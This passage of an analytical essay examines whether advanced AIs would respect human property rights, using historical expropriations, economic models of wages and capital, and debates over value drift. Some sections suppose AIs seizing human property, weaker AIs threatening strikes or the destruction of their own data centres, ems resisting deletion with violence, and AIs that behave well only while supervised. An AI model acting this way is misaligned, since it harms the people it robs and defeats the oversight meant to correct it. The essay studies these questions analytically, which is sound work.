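Assadi begins with the example of Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to remove all of Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere. But each of the roughly 340 million other Americans would also gain only about $3,000. Alaskans are also hard to separate from other Americans, because they have relatives in other states and someone who lives in Anchorage this year may live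 in Texas next year. Filan noted that he was in much the same position as an Alaskan, and that AIs would not be in the same position as unproductive humans. The example shows why p might be high for a group that blends into the rest of the population.

Assadi's main historical case is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and abolished private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their population. The world war and the civil war caused some of this collapse, so the figures overstate the damage done by the seizures. Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years.

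In Russia, the Bolsheviks took property from almost anyone who had any, so the case shows how large d can be when nobody feels safe. In the illustration, a 4% chance of damaging trust would be enough to deter the AIs if they stood to lose 80% of V instead of 20%. But the Russian case gives little help in estimating p when the victims belong to one clearly marked group.

The dispossession of Native Americans is a better test. British and American governments recognised Native nations as owners of their land and bought it from them by treaty. During the nineteenth century, Congress, the courts, presidents and the army changed the rules to help settlers get land. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022) found in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that as settlers' property rights grew stronger, Indigenous ones grew weaker and the government increasingly disregarded them. Ilia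 Murtazashvili calls the treatment of Native property a "selective enforcement regime", in a country that economists often cite as an example of secure private ownership. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934. The losses did not stop settlers from buying, selling and borrowing against their own land.

Assadi argues that this policy was a mistake even on selfish grounds. Thomas Jefferson had encouraged tribes to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and give up the rest. The Cherokees took it up and adopted a government like the American one, but Andrew Jackson's administration removed them anyway. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, which made the later wars worse. This hurt the government's dealings with the remaining victims, but settlers did not stop trusting one another's titles, so p was close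 to zero in the sense that matters here. AIs that seized all human property at once would have no further victims to negotiate with.

Assadi accepts that total expropriation probably served the conquerors' interests in one case, the colonisation of Tasmania. He attributes this to the enormous gap in technology and the lack of any shared legal system. He expects people to be safer if AIs develop gradually within human institutions. The Cherokees' case fits this explanation badly, since they had treaties with the United States and had reorganised their society along American lines.

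The history of Germany's Jews fits it even less well. They had held equal civil rights throughout the country since 1871. They used the same courts and land registers as other Germans and owned firms jointly with them, much as Hanson wanted people and AIs to do. In 1933 they numbered about half a million, less than 1% of the population. The Nazi government took away their citizenship in 1935. In April 1938 it ordered them to register assets above 5,000 Reichsmarks, and after the pogrom that November it imposed a collective levy of 1 billion Reichsmarks on them. It forced Jewish owners to sell their remaining businesses, often for a fraction of their value, and later confiscated the property of Jews it deported.

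Most other German owners kept their property, and many bought Jewish firms cheaply. The economy continued to grow until the war. The government did seize the assets of trade unions and of the Communist and Social Democratic parties in 1933, and the steel magnate Fritz Thyssen lost his fortune in 1939 after breaking with the regime. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, a pastor who first supported Hitler and turned against him when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry. Persecution did spread, as Niemöller came to warn, but before the war an owner who was neither Jewish nor an opponent of the government had little reason to expect the state to take a house or a factory. Assadi treats the Holocaust as a product of irrational ideology, which may be a reason to think AIs would not want to imitate it, but the robbery still left most other owners secure.

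In Uganda, by contrast, Idi Amin announced in August 1972 that the country's Asians, most of them of Indian descent, had ninety days to leave. About 50,000 to 80,000 people left. They had run much of Uganda's trade and industry, and the government gave thousands of their shops, firms and farms to soldiers and other supporters. Within months it was also taking over British-owned companies, and soldiers were taking property from African Ugandans. The economy declined for the rest of Amin's rule.

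In Uganda, insecurity did spread beyond the Asians, as Hanson would expect. But Amin had come to power in a coup and his army answered to no court, so other owners might have been in danger even if the Asians had stayed. Uganda also lost the people who knew how to run the businesses. AIs would not lose such knowledge by excluding people if, as Yudkowsky assumed, people no longer contributed anything.

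These cases are too few to estimate p, but they make it hard to believe that p is always high. Insecurity spread most in Russia and Uganda, where other owners also had little protection, and least in the United States, where settlers had votes and courts of their own. This pattern could weaken Hanson's argument, because AIs with excellent institutions might be able to rob people more safely than AIs with poor ones.

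### Why an AI might still fear being next

No settler expected to end up in the Cherokee's position, but an AI that is useful today may be as useless in twenty years as people are now. Assadi relies on this difference. In the interview he imagined three types of AI, A, B and C, from weakest to strongest. If the B and C types seize human property because humans produce nothing, the A types learn that the same will happen to them when they stop being useful.

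Filan objected that AIs could draw the boundary at usefulness, cutting out whoever produces nothing and keeping everyone who produces something. The A types would then be safe as long as they worked. Assadi answered that the A types would expect to become obsolete eventually, while still owning what they had saved. A rule that lets others take the property of the unproductive would be bad for them, as it is for anyone who expects to retire.

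Suppose the A types would receive 5 of the 50 taken from people. They already own 40, and they think the seizure creates a 20% chance of losing it all later. Their expected loss of 8 exceeds their gain of 5, so they oppose the plan even though the AIs as a whole might gain. Assadi thinks the C types would care about a general strike, even if they don't care about the A types' fears for their own sake. If weaker AIs did 40% of the work and refused to continue on the same terms, a seizure could cost the strongest AIs more than it brought in.

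The weaker AIs would have to organise the strike, and the strongest could try to buy some of them off. In Weingast's model, citizens who police their government face a similar difficulty, because their differences make it hard to act together without central direction. Filan thought robbing AIs would be more tempting than robbing people, because the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same hardware. The weaker AIs therefore have good reason to resist any precedent for robbery. Assadi added that they could threaten to destroy their own data centres first.

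All this depends on AIs expecting to fall behind. If engineers can keep upgrading an old AI so that it stays useful, it has much less reason to expect that what happens to people will later happen to it. Assadi asked why people could not have upgrades too. Filan thought AIs would probably be easier to upgrade, because their designers could plan for it from the start, whereas human brains did not evolve to be upgraded.

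## What would people live on when their work is worth little?

Hanson compared people to retirees because he expected them to live on what they owned once AIs could do their jobs better. A nurse who moves abroad to work needs a country that wants nurses and accepts her qualifications. If she instead moves at seventy and lives on her savings, she doesn't need a job. Hanson thought even a modest income from property should buy a comfortable life in a world made rich by AIs.

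Hanson's retirees have to live on what they own, but many real retirees saved little while they worked and depend on pensions that a government pays out of younger people's taxes.

Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* gives the example of cars replacing horses. People with a strong family preference for working with horses could expect their wages to fall behind other people's. The horses did far worse, because most could no longer earn enough to pay for their keep. Hanson did not expect the same to happen to people. Unlike horses, people can save and own property. Interest rates have long been high and most wages are well above subsistence, so modest savings today could support many descendants, provided that property stayed secure.

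Hanson also discussed the fear of being outbid for a sea view, which is different from becoming poor. Someone whose income doubles while the neighbours' incomes rise tenfold loses the view but can buy twice as much bread as before. The loss becomes serious if people are also outbid for the land they need for housing and food.

### Gains from trade and the cost of living

Economists' standard answer to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to sell is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

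| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns. But it gives up 22.5 buns for every 10 hot dogs it makes, whereas Sylvania gives up only 15. Sylvania therefore makes only hot dogs, 45 in total, and trades 15 of them to Freedonia for 30 buns. Both countries get what they wanted with less work.

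The calculation does not guarantee that Sylvanians earn enough to live on. Yudkowsky points out that it assumes everyone remains available to work, whatever it costs to keep them alive. After cars arrived, a horse's work was not always worth the price of its hay.

A further example, using the author's own numbers, shows how this could happen to people. Suppose a Sylvanian rents a plot of land and works on it for 50 hours a week. Even at the best price Freedonians would pay for her hot dogs, she ends the week with about 35 hot dogs in buns. Now suppose that the Freedonian workers are AIs, which anyone can copy, and that each costs the equivalent of 10 hot dogs in buns a week in electricity and repairs. One of them, working the same hours on the same plot, makes almost 58 without trading. Its owner could pay the landlord nearly 48 a week in rent, which is more than the Sylvanian produces. She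 still gains from trade, since without it she would make only 30, but she can no longer afford the land.

If she owns the plot, the same competition makes her better off, because she can stop working and rent it out for nearly 48 a week. Hanson's argument therefore depends much more on people's property than on their comparative advantage.

Yudkowsky disputes the popular claim that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give strangers $77 just because he can spare it. People could not count on earning the sunlight through work either, he argues, because Earth would have to make better use of the light than the AIs could. Similarly, Arnault might get $77 worth of pleasure from a cookie,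 but he will not pay that much if somebody else sells one for less.

This argument is strong when applied to wages but weaker against Hanson, who expected people to keep limited rights to things like land and sunlight. Someone who owns sunlight does not have to outproduce the AIs. The more the AIs can make with the light, the more they will pay for it, as long as they respect the owner's right to refuse.

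Economists disagree about how far wages would fall. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) uses a growth model with a fixed number of workers and a growing stock of machines. In this model, workers do not starve, and their labour becomes worthless only if machines and people are perfectly interchangeable in every task. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion because it treats AIs as additional workers. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do the full range of human mental work. If AI workers multiply faster than the other things that production needs, each worker adds less to output and wages fall. Epoch AI notes that the world's computing power has doubled every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job.

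A textbook formula gives a rough idea of the effect's size. Let K be the stock of railways, buildings and other equipment, and L the number of workers, human and AI. If output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), the wage is proportional to (K/L)^(1/3). Suppose the workforce grows a thousandfold while K grows tenfold. The wage falls to (1/100)^(1/3) of its old level, or about 22%, and productivity would have to rise more than fourfold to restore it. These numbers are again the author's.

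Much of the disagreement is about how closely AIs resemble human workers. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview about his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that machines very unlike people can leave many jobs for people. But an em, a computer emulation of a human brain, does what a person does, so if ems are much better at some jobs, they are probably better at nearly all of them. He and Yudkowsky both thought that people could lose their wages, as horses lost their work.

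### People as the shareholders of an em economy

*The Age of Em* describes a world in which ems do nearly all the work. Hanson reasoned that ordinary humans would own everything the em economy grew from, so as a group they could keep substantial wealth in property, shares, bonds and patents. He thought it reasonable to hope they would become the retirees of the new world. The economist Bryan Caplan quoted and criticised this account on the blog Econlib (2016). In the MIT interview, Hanson said all humans would have to retire, but would collectively be rich and getting richer fast. Most ems would crowd into a few dense cities, leaving the rest of Earth to humans, at least for a while.

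Caplan objected to Hanson's description of these humans as "marginalized". He wrote that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginal if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, even if none of them ever ran a company. He thought ems would dominate people no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. Hanson did not answer this directly, but he asked another reader to consider how much control stockholders really have over public companies. By Hanson's account, then, people could own most of the economy without having much say in how it ran.

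Caplan also worried about how long human property would have to stay secure. Ems in the book typically run about a thousand times faster than humans, so a retirement of thirty human years would span thirty thousand years of em history. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would reach about 40% per human year, assuming about a hundred em generations a year and an independent chance for each. Hanson thought the em era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, so human savings would have to survive that change as well.

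### Which people own the capital?

A group can be rich while many of its members own nothing. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who often interviews AI researchers, examine how wealth would be distributed once machines could do every job.

They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns, though they think he was wrong about the past. *Capital* means everything productive besides labour, such as tools, buildings and computers. A third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands, so as capital accumulated, each unit earned less and workers became more valuable. Wages have taken about 60% of all income for centuries, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas. Robots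 that can swing the hammers themselves would remove this limit. Capital could then grow without running short of workers to use it, and capital's share of income could rise towards 100%.

Income would then be distributed like wealth, which is much less equally distributed than income is now. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

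Even the figure of 0.75 is based on the assumption that everyone's property gains equally from automation. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel point out that an ordinary house in Kansas City is of little use to an economy of robot factories. Much of its price comes from an ageing building or from being close to other people. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Hanson listed real estate among the things that could support human retirees, but most homeowners own very little land.

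Company shares should do better, but far fewer people own them. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded stock that households hold, while the poorest half own 1%. Private companies account for 19% of corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, and small investors usually cannot buy shares in them.

Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise a good deal but doubts it would reach 100%. For that to happen without labour becoming worthless, investment would have to stay profitable however much capital people accumulated. Owners must earn enough to replace worn-out machines and make saving worthwhile, which is harder when rapid progress soon makes machines obsolete. Capital might therefore stop growing when its share reaches 60% or 70%.

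If so, many people could still live by working. If the economy grew tenfold while the share going to human wages halved from 60% to 30%, total wages would still be five times as high. Trammell and Patel themselves say wages might be very high in absolute terms even after full automation. The danger of starvation comes from the case Epoch AI describes, in which AIs compete directly with people for jobs, land and energy.

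### Growing richer while owning a smaller share

Owners could also fall behind the AIs. Imagine an economy that grows at a steady 20% a year because everyone except humans reinvests everything they earn. Humans earn the same 20% on their wealth but spend 2% of it each year. The example is the author's, with growth compounding continuously:

- Human wealth grows in proportion to e^(0.18t), where t is the number of years, so it doubles about every four years.
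- The whole economy grows in proportion to e^(0.20t).
- The human share therefore shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.02t), so it halves about every 35 years.

A family starts with $1 million, and a plot of land costs $500,000. If the price of land rises with the economy, the family's position changes like this:

| Year | Family's wealth | Price of the plot | Plots the family could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
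| 0 | $1 million | $500,000 | 2 |
| 35 | $545 million | $548 million | 1 |
| 70 | $297 billion | $601 billion | ½ |

After seventy years the family has a fortune of hundreds of billions and can buy far more of anything that factories make cheaply, but it cannot afford the plot. If it had bought the land at the start, it would still have somewhere to live. Renting would not solve the problem, because rents would rise with the price of land.

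Land prices would keep up with the economy as long as landowners received a constant share of income. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of income now goes to natural resources, and they expect that share to stay low for a long time. If solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world, they think the share would approach 100%, and land prices would then rise faster than the example assumes.

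The human share falls only because the AIs that own capital spend nothing. If they also consumed 2% of their wealth, the share would hold steady. Trammell and Patel argue that when nearly all income comes from capital, whoever saves most persistently ends up with most of it. People have to spend money on food, so an AI that wants only to accumulate wealth has an advantage over them.

Human investors might also earn lower returns. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares people to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed a lot of money. Yet within one or two centuries the aristocrats had lost most of their relative power, peacefully in many countries. The best returns came from new kinds of capital, and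 much of the growth went to new firms that could fund their expansion from their own profits.

An index fund, which buys a little of every large listed company, would not fully protect people from this, because it mostly holds established businesses. AIs would probably know sooner than human investors which new businesses were worth owning. If people earned 15% in the example while the economy grew at 20%, their share would halve about every ten years instead of every 35.

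One reader of the essay replied that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that people notice the families who kept their money and forget those who lost it. The first reply matters more for Hanson's argument, since retirees need enough to live on but don't need an aristocrat's power. A third reader thought people would keep most of their capital if they had faithful AI advisers. Human investors would then know as much as their rivals, though they would still have to spend some of their income.

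### How much would AIs let people own?

The human owners in *The Age of Em* start out with nearly everything. If the law protects all of it, the AIs have to put up with something close to the system of rich "ancients" that Hanson had said nobody would enforce.

Ordinary spending could slowly reduce the human share without anyone breaking the law. In the example above, people who began with everything would still own more than half after 34 years, and would take about 230 years to fall to 1%. With the lower return of 15%, reaching 1% would take about 66 years. For decades, then, AIs would do nearly all the work while most of the income went to people. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would replace such a system, and Hanson left the question open. It matters most during those decades.

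Governments have sometimes abolished an extreme form of ownership but kept the ordinary kind. Trammell and Patel mention fee tails, which kept an estate in one family by preventing each heir from selling it. Most Western countries abolished them one or two centuries ago but kept private ownership of land. This supports Hanson's belief that a legal system can drop some claims and keep others. But the reform typically gave the current heir more control of the estate, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a majority wants to take income away from owners.

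Hanson's example also concerned only a few ancients. If billions of people each have a modest holding, AIs might regard these as billions of ordinary claims, much like their own. Or they might consider the holdings together and see one group collecting most of the world's income for doing nothing. By Hanson's reasoning, the largest fortunes would be the least secure, and Trammell and Patel's figures suggest that a few people would hold most of the human share.

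In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but asks why humans should remain the main owners of capital. He argues that if AIs may own property and are better investors, they will end up with it. If they may not own property, he expects them to find it hard to do business. He also finds it odd to assume that property rights will last forever while calling for heavy taxes on wealth. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

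### People who start with nothing

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares, even indirectly. Hanson said in the MIT interview that everyone should have assets or insurance before ems arrive, because the change could take as little as five years once it began. People with no spare income cannot follow that advice by themselves.

Much of the world is worse placed. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones mainly by importing equipment and making better use of their workers. Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop once equipment can run without workers, leaving each country's income roughly in proportion to the capital it already has. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for little of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.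 A landless labourer in such a country could lose their wage and own no share in the machines that replaced them.

*Life after work*, by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, argues that full automation would make the world so rich that even a small amount of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. It suggests that if American tax revenue grew with the economy, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. But it accepts that people who owned almost nothing before automation and relied only on wages might lead dreary lives or even starve.

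Some people without capital might earn a living by working for people who own it. In *What remains scarce after AGI*, Imas and Trammell discuss a "relational sector" of jobs in which customers care that a person does the work. A retired shareholder might want a human music teacher even if a machine taught just as well, and the teacher would receive part of the income from the shareholder's machines. These jobs depend on human owners continuing to prefer human workers and staying rich, because an AI that owned the machines would have less reason to want music lessons.

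Everyone else would need help from governments or donors. Zvi calls all such help charity once the recipients have no bargaining power, but he thinks it would be cheap, because a very small tax on so rich an economy could support everyone alive. Trammell and Patel favour steep taxes on large fortunes and inheritances, with payments to people who inherit little, perhaps starting at birth. They admit that these taxes would slow growth. Albrecht adds that as long as production still needs workers, taxing capital also lowers wages, because businesses invest less.

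Owners could avoid the taxes by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital after about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. They conclude that a lasting tax on capital would need international agreement, and that a fast-growing tax haven might become too powerful for other countries to punish.

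The timing of help could matter as much as its generosity. If governments gave everyone shares while people still controlled the law, the recipients would become owners, and Hanson's reasons for respecting property would apply to them too. A yearly benefit, by contrast, depends on somebody continuing to collect the tax and pay it out. Under Hanson's argument, AIs have a reason not to take what people already own, but no reason to support people who never owned anything.

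## Is value change through AI like value change between generations?

A woman who retires abroad at seventy and lives to a hundred will see her neighbours' grandchildren end up running the country, and they may care about things she finds strange. Hanson thinks people living among AIs would be in much the same position, and that older generations have always been in it. *Value drift* means change over time in what the agents who shape the world want. Hanson argues that it would continue without AI, so people who fear what AIs may come to want should fear their own descendants about as much.

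His comparison combines three questions that may have different answers. Will the successors kill or rob people who are still alive? Will the successors' own lives have any worth? And does the change pass through the biology and upbringing that parents and children share? Law can do something about killing and robbery, but very little about the other two questions.

### From hunters to ems

By 2008, Hanson was already comparing ems with earlier upheavals. He imagined firms training one em at great expense, making millions of copies, and evicting the copies from their hardware once the training was obsolete. Shulman doubted that the copies would accept eviction without resisting. He thought a close-knit group of millions facing deletion might turn to politics or violence, perhaps in alliance with other ems who expected the same fate.

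Hanson replied that ordinary people in poor societies had accepted mass slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of old people who could no longer work. He regarded modern horror at such deaths as a luxury of rich people. Ems might care very little about the end of one copy while other copies of the same mind lived on. He suggested training each em's copies in several trades, so that some copies would survive if one trade disappeared, and letting copies of the same em own the hardware and switch it off.

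Many readers would find this repugnant, but Hanson thought that hunters had felt the same about farming, and farmers about industry. In each case, the few groups that adopted the new way of life did so well that they converted or displaced the others.

His 2018 post *On Value Drift* gives a more general account. Competition spreads the values of whoever wins, chance events shift power from some people to others, and individuals and cultures change in complicated ways. Values tied to entrenched systems change more slowly. Hanson thought the path looked like a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction, with no obvious limit to how far it could go. He also thought values drift faster when society changes faster. The pace of social change has risen in a few large jumps, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, so another jump could suddenly speed up the drift.

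Hanson expected machines to outcompete people at nearly all jobs within a few centuries, but he did not see how this made value drift much worse. On this view, AI mainly makes the drift faster. Human culture already produces a very wide range of values, and genetic engineering would widen it. An AI could in principle have any values, but early AIs would take over people's roles or work close to people, and he thought this should force them to "express pretty human-like values".

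He also questioned whether speed matters. He suggested that someone who cares less about the distant future should measure distance by how much has changed, not by the calendar. That may be reasonable for someone thinking about remote descendants, but it is little help to someone who lives through the change. Among ems as fast as those in *The Age of Em*, the retiree would see thousands of years of change in one lifetime, which no earlier generation has had to do.

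Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, used this comparison to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how it was trained. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that natural selection would produce people who like ice cream and sucralose. They expect powerful AIs to want equally surprising things, and to kill people to get them.

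Hanson thought this argument would "prove way too much", because selection and training will also shape future humans, through genes and culture. If we divide our changed descendants into a small "us" and a big "them", we cannot predict what "they" will want either. By the same reasoning, they would kill us, so we ought to prevent any powerful, changed descendants from existing.

He also doubted that joy is rare among possible minds, that training reveals nothing about what a mind will want later, and that people can influence AIs only at the start. People might instead spend a long period responding to what AIs do and rewarding the behaviour they like.

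### Killing and robbery

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, reconstructs Hanson as arguing that people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder people and violate property rights, and more likely to create a future with almost no value. Hanson rejects both beliefs and concludes that the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group. Carlsmith divides the support for this argument into two claims: that AIs will be more like us than the usual warnings suggest, and that future humans will be less like us than we assume.

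Carlsmith thinks the claim about AIs needs more argument, because an AI trained to do a job that people used to do may behave well in it without having values much like theirs. He also thinks Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social pressure would still restrain AIs if they held most of the power to use force.

Human generations give only limited evidence about how AIs would behave. Young people rarely kill their parents, even when they disagree with them about religion, sex and politics. Their parents raised them, and they can usually expect to inherit the house within a few decades. Police and judges also have ageing parents, so they have a personal reason to protect older people. An AI might have no such attachment to humans, and it might never inherit land that they keep leaving to each other.

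The larger changes that Hanson cites are more worrying precedents. Farmers were often a separate people from the foragers whose hunting grounds they took over, not the foragers' own grandchildren with new ideas. Hanson himself wrote that others "converted or displaced" groups that kept the old ways. In an interview about ten years after *The Age of Em*, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he called it a fairly robust prediction that the more capable newcomers would run the world and everyone else would be "at their mercy". He compared this to farmers replacing foragers and industrialists replacing farmers, and advised people of the old kind to join the new world as best they could.

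That advice doesn't fit well with his picture of the retiree abroad, who relies on the courts so that she isn't at anyone's mercy. But his case for the courts doesn't depend on the comparison with generations. A judge can punish a murder or reverse a theft without knowing what either party finds meaningful. People may be safe among successors with very strange values if AIs have good enough reasons of their own to keep the law, but without those reasons, knowing that values have always changed is little comfort.

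### Would the successors' lives be worth anything?

In December 2008 Yudkowsky asked Hanson what good the future would hold if almost nobody in it wanted what people now value. He gave his own answer the next month in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He wrote that any future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth".

He said he would have no problem with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand, and he expected something like that if things went right. But he feared that a small omission from an AI's values would leave the universe dull.

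One of Yudkowsky's examples is a mind with almost every human value except boredom. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy most but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has never had one. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky was not sure such an AI could exist.

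These minds would not notice that anything was missing, because repetition looks like a mistake only to somebody who dislikes it. Yudkowsky argued more generally that valuable things come about because somebody who values them acts to create them, so once nobody values them, nobody will act to bring them back.

Yudkowsky thought the human wish for a steady supply of novelty for its own sake was one particular product of evolution. One could object that competition would give boredom to any successful mind because boredom is useful. An animal that never tries a new feeding ground, for example, will miss better ones. He answered that most agents would explore only as much as it helped them, and would then use the best option over and over.

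Hanson discussed these worries with the AI researcher Katja Grace in a recorded conversation. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, gives an edited paraphrase. Grace was troubled by the thought of a process that experiences nothing and only tries to make a number go up. Hanson suggested that experience might be cheap to provide. He argued that customers who care whether their AI assistants and cooks are conscious will pay more for ones that seem to be, by his guess at least 5% more, and that the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious might be to make it conscious. Grace thought people might prefer servants that experience nothing.

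Hanson's answer depends heavily on who the customers are. Someone choosing a companion might pay for real feeling, but a firm choosing software to check invoices has no obvious reason to, and an AI buying from another AI may have even less. Hanson also dismissed a universe of paperclips as cartoonish, because he could not imagine the evolutionary conditions that would favour it. That is a fair objection to the paperclip scenario, but it does not rule out a busy, varied and competitive economy in which nobody enjoys anything, since unfeeling workers might do just as well in a growing economy.

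Hanson also asked Grace how general the things she wanted to preserve were. She might accept the loss of a song if people still liked hip hop, the loss of hip hop if they still liked music, and even the loss of music if they had some other difficult and expressive art. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replied that she had a reason to preserve whatever she did value. Yudkowsky's examples are also far more general than a taste in songs. Someone could be unsure whether music matters in itself and still be confident that a future without conscious experience would be a terrible loss.

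Hanson told Info-Tech Research Group that he cares little whether the future shares all his cultural values, but that he wants it full of beings who are about as content as most humans have been, or who find their lives as meaningful. He would like there to be far more of them. Yudkowsky's question applies to this wish too, because somebody may have to want those lives to go well. Joy will probably arise without anyone protecting it if it is common among minds, as Hanson suspects, but not if it is rare. Nobody yet knows how to test whether it is common or rare.

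Law cannot settle this either, since a court can enforce a contract between two AIs that feel nothing. Secure property would still do some good, because people who kept it could go on caring for their children and paying for music and conversation. If they owned 1% of the world, that part might be a good place to live, but their property rights would not give the other 99% any value.

### How far can human values drift?

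Grace suggested to Hanson that some values change a lot while underlying ones, such as wanting to be happy, change little. She thought biology might keep human values within limits that would not apply to AIs. Hanson answered that people in ancient societies cared much less about happiness than we do, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how varied human values can be.

Zvi took Grace's side in a later conversation that Lantz also paraphrases. Hanson said people from the ancient world might be upset that we have abandoned their gods, talk back to our elders, indulge ourselves and put romance before family duty. Zvi thought an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would see a lot of good in today's world once the shock wore off. Zvi himself would not be delighted by a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, but would mostly accept it. He attributed this to the way biological humans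 work.

A small model, the author's own, makes the disagreement clearer. Let x be how far a society's values lie, along one dimension, from the values that human biology favours. Each generation inherits a fraction *a* of that distance and adds a random step e, typically of size 1:

x(next generation) = a·x + e

If a = 1, values follow the random walk that Hanson describes. If they start at zero, their typical distance from it after n generations is √n, which is 10 after a hundred generations and 100 after ten thousand. If a = 0.9, biology pulls each generation a tenth of the way back to zero, and the typical distance never exceeds 1/√(1 − 0.81), or about 2.3.

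If AI made change a hundred times faster, values on a random walk would typically move 10 units in the time one human generation now takes. In a population with a = 0.9, they would approach the limit of 2.3 units sooner but would not typically move beyond it. Hanson's claim that AI mainly changes the speed therefore holds only if little or nothing pulls human values back.

Hanson's evidence from anthropology suggests that values change a lot between generations, but that is compatible with human biology exerting a pull on them. History can't show how values would change without human biology, since everyone in it has had a human brain. Hanson's argument is stronger for the distant future, because genetic engineering and the editing of ems could weaken the pull for our own descendants as well.

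AIs' values might also drift less than people's. Hanson suggested in *On Value Drift* that designers could store an AI's values in a small, separate part of the system, with several backups, and protect it from changes elsewhere. Each such AI would keep its values, but the mix of values in the world could still change as some AIs grew richer or outcompeted others.

### Raising an AI

Hanson's other reason for expecting AIs to resemble us is upbringing. He told Grace that adults put children in situations where they have to act as if they share the adults' values, and that the children eventually acquire those values. He expected AIs to learn the same way, because AIs that act as if they share our values would sell best. He thought they would even take up our arguments, and care about Plato versus Aristotle or *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars* as sincerely as people do.

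A child is born with a brain that evolved to learn from other humans. An AI can learn from the same books and conversations without such a brain, and its makers have to discover how this learning affected it. Two readers of Hanson's 2025 post disagreed about whether developers could predict this. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gives animals simple ways to detect useful things, and these also respond to new things that closely resemble the useful ones. He suggested that developers might predict an AI's mistakes similarly. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism from natural selection. He added that knowing a surprise is likely may not help a developer much without knowing what it will be.

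Another reader quoted the writer Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Natural selection often rewards selfishness, but breeders made dogs friendly by controlling which ones reproduced. Companies similarly keep the AIs that customers like and change the ones that misbehave. This is good evidence that selection can produce friendly behaviour without human biology. The comparison also suggests that the friendliness might end when people stop controlling the selection, because Boudry calls an animal domesticated only while people control its breeding. Hanson made a similar concession in 2018, when he wrote that if developers keep testing and adjusting AIs, the main danger from AI values will come after people stop watching so closely.

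Law could require developers to keep testing and adjusting their AIs for longer. But it cannot give an AI a human childhood or make an AI that behaves well under supervision keep doing so after the supervision ends.

### Has any generation chosen its future?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, supports part of Hanson's comparison in a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. He points out that humanity has never had much control over its future, although people often describe the danger of AI as "losing control of our future". Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace foraging, that slavery should become common or that states should grow more complex. He argues that no generation really gets to choose what comes next as long as competition is strong or values drift at random.

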